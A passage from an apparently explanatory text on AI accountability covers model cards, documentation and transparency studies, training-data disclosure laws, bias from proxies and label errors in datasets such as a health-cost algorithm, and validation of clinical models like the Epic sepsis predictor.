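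| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combinations of groups | All patients 90%; men 92%, women 88%; under 75 92%, 75 and over 88%; women aged 75 and over 66% |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and what the developer did about them | Nurses may relax about patients the model does not flag; training for nurses covers this |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Assess women aged 75 and over without the score. Test locally before any use in a rural hospital |

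The last figure in the quantitative analyses is the most important one on the card. Of the 1,000 intensive-care patients, 100 were women aged 75 or over, and the model missed 34 of them. This is not visible in the averages for women or for older people, because the model caught 95% of the younger women and 95% of the older men. Mitchell and colleagues ask for results to be reported for combinations of groups, and explain why with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of refusing to hire black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and black people, but the women it hired were white secretaries and the black people were men in factory jobs.

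The metrics entry also uses admission to intensive care as a proxy for needing it. If doctors admit frail patients less readily than others with the same need, the model will learn to predict admission less often for them, and its recall will not fall because recall counts only patients who were admitted.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a real system, a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Some users had already noticed that its first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routinely filling in a card might have revealed the problem sooner. They are less demanding about training data, and accept that a company may be unable to describe data that are proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement.

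### From a card to a consequence

For a card to make anyone accountable, several things have to happen in turn. The triage developer has to disclose the 66% figure. Someone at the hospital who understands the figure has to read it and be able to act on it, for example by not using the score for older women. If the hospital ignores the warning, there has to be a consequence, perhaps from a regulator or a patient's family. Mitchell and colleagues hope that people affected by a model will use its card to pursue remedies.

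The sequence can fail at the start, because the developer writes the model card. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and they doubt that cards can soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. A developer could leave out the results for older women and still report a good overall score of 90%.

A truthful model card may be misread, for example by a purchasing manager who doesn't realise that a model that scores 90% overall can score 66% for one group. A reader who does understand the card may be unable to act on it because the hospital has already signed the contract. Users can also ignore a stated purpose, as many communities did with the VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire. A hospital that knowingly misuses the triage model may face no penalty if no law covers what it did.

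### Which fields developers leave empty

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a card, and those models accounted for over 90% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

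| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly explain how they built a model, and seldom how well it works or where it fails. Some of the missing evaluations may be in the academic papers that popular cards cite. But a keyword search can also overstate what is documented, because it counts a section without judging its contents. Where developers did report results, they usually gave one figure for the whole test set, which would have hidden the results for older women in the triage example. Among the top 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, which may protect the developer as much as it informs the user.

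The environmental sections support the worry about automation. Software for building models had apparently generated about 85% of these sections from a template, which filled in a neglected field without requiring any thought from the developer.

Documentation looks better on some points in a smaller, later sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered evaluation metrics, about 60% covered out-of-scope uses and only about 20% covered interpretability. Its sample and scoring differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

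Liang and colleagues also tested whether fuller cards increase downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee and co-author of the paper wrote cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, working in two batches. Each card took about 40 minutes and came to roughly 600 words. The team measured how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models that it left alone. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the trial included too few models to support a firm conclusion.

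Downloads are an odd measure of success because a good card should discourage some people from using a model, such as a children's hospital considering the triage model. The trial did not examine whether readers chose more suitable models or used them more carefully.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large AI companies have far more staff to write documentation than most Hugging Face contributors do. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score these companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. A company gets one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about the resources used to build its flagship model, the model itself, and its use. The table draws on the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

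| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which let companies use their reports to publish information they had never released before. They did so for an average of 16.6 items. According to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, AI21 Labs improved by 50 points but OpenAI by only one.

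The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for. Participation also dropped, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Stanford University (2025) reports that Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may explain part of its fall, but Meta did.

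Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition are safer, since every company faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data, computing power and labour used to build their models, averaging 9.2 of the 34 available points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got no more than three each, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or training on the answers.

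These scores concern the flagship models of May 2025, which companies have since replaced. *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) suggests that the weakness persists. It applies the index's criteria for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, to 41 releases of language models, which met an average of 8.9 of 24 requirements. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, averaged only 5.2, so access to a model evidently does not guarantee information about its origins. Models that were open-source or reproducible averaged 16.1.

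*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports higher scores than the index, but its models and questions are different. Its 39 models averaged 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. A transparency score depends on which facts the researchers decide to count. A high score also doesn't mean good conduct, since a company can earn a point on the index by disclosing that it pays its data workers badly.

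### What companies disclose about training data

Lawmakers have started to demand the information that companies are least willing to give. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Using an official six-page template, providers have to describe their public and private datasets, material collected from websites, any data from their own users, and any synthetic data, which other AI models generate. They also have to explain how they handled limits on text and data mining and how they removed illegal content. The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems.

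Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. Companies had little reason to hurry, because the European AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The low count therefore reflects the first few months, when companies faced no penalty for failing to comply.

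The researchers graded the summaries they found on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The other three scored between 82% and 88% for transparency. Bria AI, which produced one of these three, had an easier task because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information.

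Blankvoort and colleagues also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but did not carry the official title. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft had answered a question about whether public data went into training by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Such grades mainly reward a provider for filling in the form properly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain why outsiders struggle to check whether the answers are true. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so its output may give no sign that the text was in the training data.

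Some critics focus on California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary must state where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. A novelist can learn from this summary that a company used copyrighted works. To find out whether it used her novel, she would need to submit the book and get a yes or no, and the law gives her no right to do that. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about copyright measures more widely. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work, which would tell the novelist whether her book was used but not how much it influenced what the model writes.

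AB 2013 is also weak on enforcement, which it assigns to no particular agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A frank disclosure might lead to a copyright claim for far more, so a developer could sensibly decide not to disclose.

Advocates of disclosure compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues reply that American regulators have barely enforced those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped sampling at random.

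### When full disclosure is not enough

Better enforcement would fix some of this, but even if every developer filled in every field truthfully, the advertisement for careers in science and technology would still have reached more men than women. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who ran that field test, traced the gap to the price of advertising to women. That price depended on what other advertisers were willing to pay, so it appeared nowhere in the code. A model card could have mentioned the disparity only if the developer had already run a similar test.

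Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise transparency more generally. According to Shen and colleagues, they question it as an ideal and doubt that transparency for its own sake is an effective way to hold algorithms to account. The advertisement example supports them, since a person could see the whole program and still not know what it would do among real bidders. Yet Crawford also co-wrote the datasheets proposal, so she evidently thinks documentation is worth having.

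Defenders of documentation say they never expected it to work alone. Mitchell and colleagues want outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback alongside model cards. Shen and colleagues call disclosure a "necessary first step" in protecting personal data and look to privacy law for the remaining protection. On this view, audit and redress require documentation, even if it repairs nothing itself.

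People can discover harm without relying on a developer's documentation. Lambrecht and Tucker found the disparity by running the advertisement and comparing who saw it. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, learned that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face when she tried them.

The case for documentation is stronger when somebody has to prove who was at fault. If the triage model failed to flag an elderly woman and she waited too long, her family could learn of the failure from the hospital's own records. They could then use the model card to show that the developer had warned against using the score for women of her age, and that the hospital had used it anyway. But the developer could use the same card to argue that the hospital alone was to blame.

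## Can better data make a system fair?

Users can learn about a dataset's flaws from its datasheet, but someone still has to fix them. People who call for "better data" often conflate four problems, and collecting more data reliably helps with only one of them.

| Problem | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| People are missing | A set of chest X-rays includes few black patients | Yes, if it comes from the missing people |
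| Labels are wrong | An annotator files a letter as a memo | Only if the errors are random; otherwise the new labels repeat them |
| A proxy stands for the wrong thing | A hospital treats the cost of care as a measure of need | No; the developer has to predict something else |
| The records are accurate but the past was unjust | Loan files show whom prejudiced officers refused | No; somebody has to decide not to repeat the past |

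Schwartz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a habit of going "where the data is". Researchers choose a dataset because it is available, then adapt their question to fit it.

Some missing data is also impossible to collect. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed a product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets. The most severe crashes destroy the hardware that would record them. The product owner explained that a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. Another 10,000 records from the same hardware would leave the same gap. Synthetic data may not fill it either, because examples generated from a few real cases tend to cluster around those cases.

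### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next, and did not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

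Outsiders can rarely examine the inner workings of such software, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, target and scores, along with the later costs and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. They could therefore compare people who had received the same score. The software looked fair when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. It looked unfair when judged by health, because black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

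A black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score because black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. The claims data recorded spending correctly, but that spending reflected past inequality and was a bad proxy for health needs.

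Among the patients the software automatically put forward, 17.7% were black. To estimate the share without the disparity, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker black patients just below it, until the people on either side were equally ill. The black share rose to 46.5%. This figure shows the size of the gap when illness is measured by chronic conditions, not the result of a repair.

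In a separate test of an actual repair, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| The model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
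| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of black patients but made the forecast of cost less accurate. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer had not yet put the change into its product when the paper appeared, so this result concerns scores, not the care patients received.

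The new target, the number of chronic conditions, is also a proxy for need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses in medical records can reflect a clinician's judgement and a clinic's resources as well as disease. The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than spending, but it may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

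### Why balanced data would not have caught it

If a developer worried about representation had added black patients until they made up half the data, the model would have estimated more precisely how little hospitals spend on them.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, took a sample of 1,024 patients, half black and half white, and estimated how much data a model would need to learn each group's pattern for a given outcome. A large difference suggests that the outcome doesn't mean the same thing for both groups. When they used total cost to define high-risk patients, they estimated that a model would need roughly 40% more data for one group than for the other, even though the sample was balanced. When they used chronic conditions, they found no significant difference. A developer can therefore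 use their method, AEquity, to decide whether to collect more data or change the target. But this was an easy test, because Obermeyer and colleagues had already published the answer.

It is less clear whether an ordinary validity check would have found the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true only if the checker accepts that the model should measure use. Jacobs and Wallach's validity tests, applied to need, would have revealed the gap between cost and need.

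### Why deleting race does not help

Leaving race out of the inputs did not protect black patients. Bias can also remain when a bank leaves out race, because an address can stand in for it. Suppose a bank's loan officers refused 10% of white applicants and 50% of black applicants, regardless of their finances. The bank then deletes race from the files and trains a model on the officers' decisions, with postcode as the only input.

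| | North postcode | South postcode |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Refusals by the old officers | 80 + 100 = 180 | 20 + 400 = 420 |
| Refusal rate the model learns | 18% | 42% |

The model treats everyone in a postcode alike. If it refuses people at the rates it has learned, it will refuse about 23% of white applicants and 37% of black applicants. Deleting race has cut the gap from 40 percentage points to 14. Real files contain many more clues. For instance, Schwartz and colleagues note that browsing history can reveal gender. Each additional clue can help a model copy the officers more closely.

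The bank could delete postcode as well, but it would soon run out of data. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that in parole decisions even the number of previous offences may reflect biased policing. Researchers may have to choose between removing everything and keeping biased data. Kusner and Loftus prefer to model how race affects each variable, so that a developer can estimate the bias and correct for it. They admit that the data alone usually can't show which causal model is right, so this approach relies on experiments, expert knowledge and clearly stated assumptions.

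The bank still needs to know applicants' race to check for such a gap, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need the data to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

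Some auditors work around the problem by guessing race from names or addresses, which introduces new errors. An auditor who assumed that everyone in the North postcode was white and everyone in the South was black would report refusal rates of 18% and 42%, a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 14.

### Wrong labels

Label errors in training data teach a model wrong answers, and label errors in test data cause its correct answers to be marked wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets. Their software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, the workers agreed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of 3.3% across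 the test sets, with about 6% in the ImageNet collection of photographs and 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the full test sets. But larger models did worse than smaller ones on the mislabelled examples once the labels were corrected, because they had learned more of the labels' systematic mistakes. An organisation with noisier data than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model.

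More recent audits have found worse problems. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of all 400,000 pages in the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole benchmark, a model with that score must have reproduced almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. Near-duplicates may have helped it do so, since 35.2% of the test pages had one in the training set. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and other defects, the 13 models they retrained gained 0.9 to 2.9 points.

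Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how developers copy labels, including incorrect ones, from older benchmarks into new ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses expert regrading of AI models' apparent mistakes to separate real errors from faulty marking and faulty questions. It concludes that leading physics benchmarks are close to saturated, which the faulty scores had hidden.

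AI can help check labels, but it can miss many errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in image benchmarks, and nearly all of those in one benchmark, ImageNet-A. Gopinath and colleagues heard about a related weakness from an engineer whose team flags bad annotations with a model it trained on the same kind of annotations. The model may therefore miss the same errors that annotators do.

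These benchmark audits mostly concern accuracy. Errors become a question of fairness when they affect some groups more than others. For example, the accuracy of pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate oxygen in the blood, varies with skin characteristics, and this has produced systematic racial bias in the readings. Collecting more readings from the same devices would not remove that bias.

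### Data cascades

Few people in AI get credit for fixing data. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) took the title of their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, from a remark by a healthcare developer in India. In 2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who applied AI to problems such as cancer detection, landslides and loans. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data compounds into later failures, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The 92% is not a failure rate for the industry, because the interviewees were describing their own projects and the researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts.

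The most common cause, which affected 54.7% of the practitioners, was that real-world conditions were messier than the training data. For example, eye-disease models trained on clean images failed when there were specks of dust. The second most common, a lack of expertise in the field where the AI would be used, affected 43.4%. In one Indian project, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Patrols that followed the model could have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers. Conflicting incentives affected 32.1% of the practitioners, and poor documentation between organisations affected 20.8%.

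The problem persists in more experienced organisations. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners between April and June 2026, more than half of them in the car industry. Teams owned particular data sources, models or checks, but no one owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

The international STANDING Together recommendations are that people who compile health datasets describe who is in them and what their limitations are, and that developers examine how those limitations could affect different groups. Following these recommendations should reveal a shortage of black patients in a dataset. It would reveal a bad target like cost only if somebody also checked whether the target meant the same thing for each group.

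### Origins and consent

A dataset can be accurate and representative even if the people in it never agreed to take part. The documents in the RVL-CDIP dataset became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of the documents, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. When they replaced the details in 445 résumés with invented ones, a classifier's predictions did not change, so researchers did not need the real details, at least for this task.

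Tracing where data comes from is a large job. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) documented the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets, in 44 collections, used to refine language models after initial training. A licence shows what the compiler of a dataset permits, but not whether the people who wrote or appear in the material agreed. Even the legal position can be unclear for the much larger collections used in initial training. One person interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues would accept only lawful content with permissive licences or explicit contracts, yet complained of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data".

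Much of that material comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It does not filter for copyright, personal information or quality, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Courts have so far leaned towards allowing AI companies to train on copyrighted works, but have been less tolerant when a company acquired its copies unlawfully. Neither legal question concerns whether a person whose face or medical history appears on a page wanted it there.

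People who object to the use of their data have no standard way of saying so. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from the web, and found refusals in image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks. Each search method found a mostly different set of images, so a developer who respected only one kind of refusal would miss most of the others. Websites can also use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone, but it doesn't cover what happens to the data after scraping. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) notes in its subtitle that platform defaults affect the measurement of opt-outs. A default setting is weak evidence of what a site's owner wants.

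### Collecting data from neglected groups

When a system is unfair because its data leaves people out, collecting more data from those people can work well. Gulamali and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where earlier software had missed disease more often in black and Hispanic patients and in people on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. They used AEquity to decide which groups' X-rays to add for each diagnosis. This reduced the gap in performance between groups by between 29% and 96.5%, and worked better than balancing the data. If one group's cases are more varied, equal numbers may not be enough, and the developer should then collect more data from that group alone. Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare data, can't add the missing variety because it only makes existing records count for more.

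The experiment did not test the burdens and risks for people who supply the data. Gulamali and colleagues used public records without names, so they did not need consent. A hospital that sets out to recruit black patients may find that some have good reasons to refuse. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research that traces some of black Americans' distrust of medicine to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. People in a small group are also easier to identify, since a rare combination of age, ethnicity and illness may match only one person.

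Better accuracy doesn't always benefit the people who provide the data. Photographs that help a phone recognise its dark-skinned owner could also help the police pick that person out of a crowd. Kusner and Loftus argue that developers should not try to solve some problems by gathering more data, and give predictive policing as an example. They say a more accurate model would not settle the ethical objections and could distract from structural problems, such as officers not living in the neighbourhoods they police. The case for targeted data collection is therefore much stronger for an X-ray model that helps to treat the patients who contribute than for a system that others will use to watch the people who supplied its data.

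Even a patient who gladly contributes data may later want to withdraw it. European law lets people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees compared this to drawing a line through points on a graph. If a point is later erased, the line stays where it was and can still be used to predict the information of the person whose point was erased.

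## What does testing show about a system in use?

A model trained on sound data can still fail to help a hospital's patients, so somebody has to test it where people use it. Sepsis alarms are a well-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Many American hospitals therefore run software that reads patients' records and alerts staff when it calculates a high risk of sepsis.

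### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on checking AI systems, distinguishes between testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Evaluation is the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of several evaluation methods.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to a sepsis alarm |
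|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging, by a documented method, how far something meets stated criteria | Should the hospital buy this alarm, or keep the one it has? |
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure | Of the sepsis patients in last year's records, how many would the model have flagged? |
| Verification | Checking the product against its specification | Does the software calculate a score every 15 minutes and send alerts to the right nurse? |
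| Validation | Checking the product against its intended use | Does the alarm help this hospital's staff to treat sepsis sooner? |

A sepsis alarm can pass verification but fail validation. If the specification asks for a model that predicts which patients will be billed for sepsis, a developer can deliver that, but a nurse needs to know who is becoming ill tonight. Validation also requires knowledge that developers rarely have. NIST points out that developers may not know how customers use a model, and that customers know their own needs but lack the developers' technical insight.

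Validation results go out of date as patients, procedures and sometimes the model itself change. Evaluators also can't test every combination of ward, shift, patient and software version, because there are too many. An alarm might work well on a surgical ward during the day but badly in an emergency department at night.

Schwartz and colleagues caution that TEVV is engineering that looks for problems after the fact and tries to fix them, which falls short of the full scientific method. A scientist would start with a hypothesis and design an experiment that could refute it. For the alarm, the hypothesis might be that patients get antibiotics sooner and die less often on wards with the alarm than on wards without it. To test this, the hospital would have to introduce the alarm on some wards, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Counting the past cases that a model would have flagged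 does not test the hypothesis.

Without a design of this kind, a team can easily mistake luck for accuracy. Suppose that 100 models each guess at random which of 20 patients have sepsis. Each model has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. A team that keeps the best model and ignores the other 99 will wrongly conclude that the model works. Schwartz and colleagues call this data dredging. They also cite an analysis of hundreds of algorithms for identifying COVID, few of which proved effective.

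Small experiments can reveal what a large test misses. The German public broadcaster BR24 examined a hiring system whose makers claimed it could assess personality from candidates' voices, words, gestures and expressions. Superficial changes altered the results, and candidates scored higher when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them.

Engineering and science are less distinct than Schwartz and colleagues imply. NIST's later outline includes interviews and quasi-experiments among its evaluation methods, so a randomised trial of an alarm could count as part of TEVV. Their warning applies to the narrower practice of evaluating a finished model only by scoring it on old data.

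### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its predictions for 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved patients developing sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported substantially better performance. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

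Much of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning to hospitals or patients. Both sides could report their figures honestly because they had tested the model against different definitions of sepsis.

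*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals that looked for the reason. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, the University of Michigan reports, and these hospitals particularly need reliable warnings.

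Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, based on signs of infection and organ dysfunction, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. This time the independent results, from 0.82 to 0.92, largely supported the developer's figures. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

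The table compares the four health systems, with the alarm set at each to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases per 1,000 visits | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Score that triggers the alarm (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
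| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alarms are false than in Oregon because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Per 1,000 visits, the model correctly flags about 11 patients and wrongly flags about 43 at MetroHealth, compared with about 38 and 110 in Oregon. The trigger scores also differ so much between sites that no single national setting would work. At Emory's setting of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

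The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of sepsis patients there.

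Results also depend on what counts as a correct alarm. The table counts each visit once, and a high score counts as correct even if sepsis follows days later. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were correct. Staff would have to investigate 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case. A hospital can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts for several hours.

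Doctors may also suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and an alarm that goes off after they have ordered antibiotics adds little. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Wong and colleagues checked the second version against the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body culture. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first sign of suspicion. The second version can therefore give staff some new information, but we cannot tell from a study of predictions whether they use it to save lives.

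### When the public consults a chatbot

A sepsis score goes to a trained nurse or doctor, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home gets the answer without a clinician's help. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this situation in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the models.

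The models named a relevant condition in the great majority of cases when tested on their own. People using them named one far less often, and did no better than the control group at either task.

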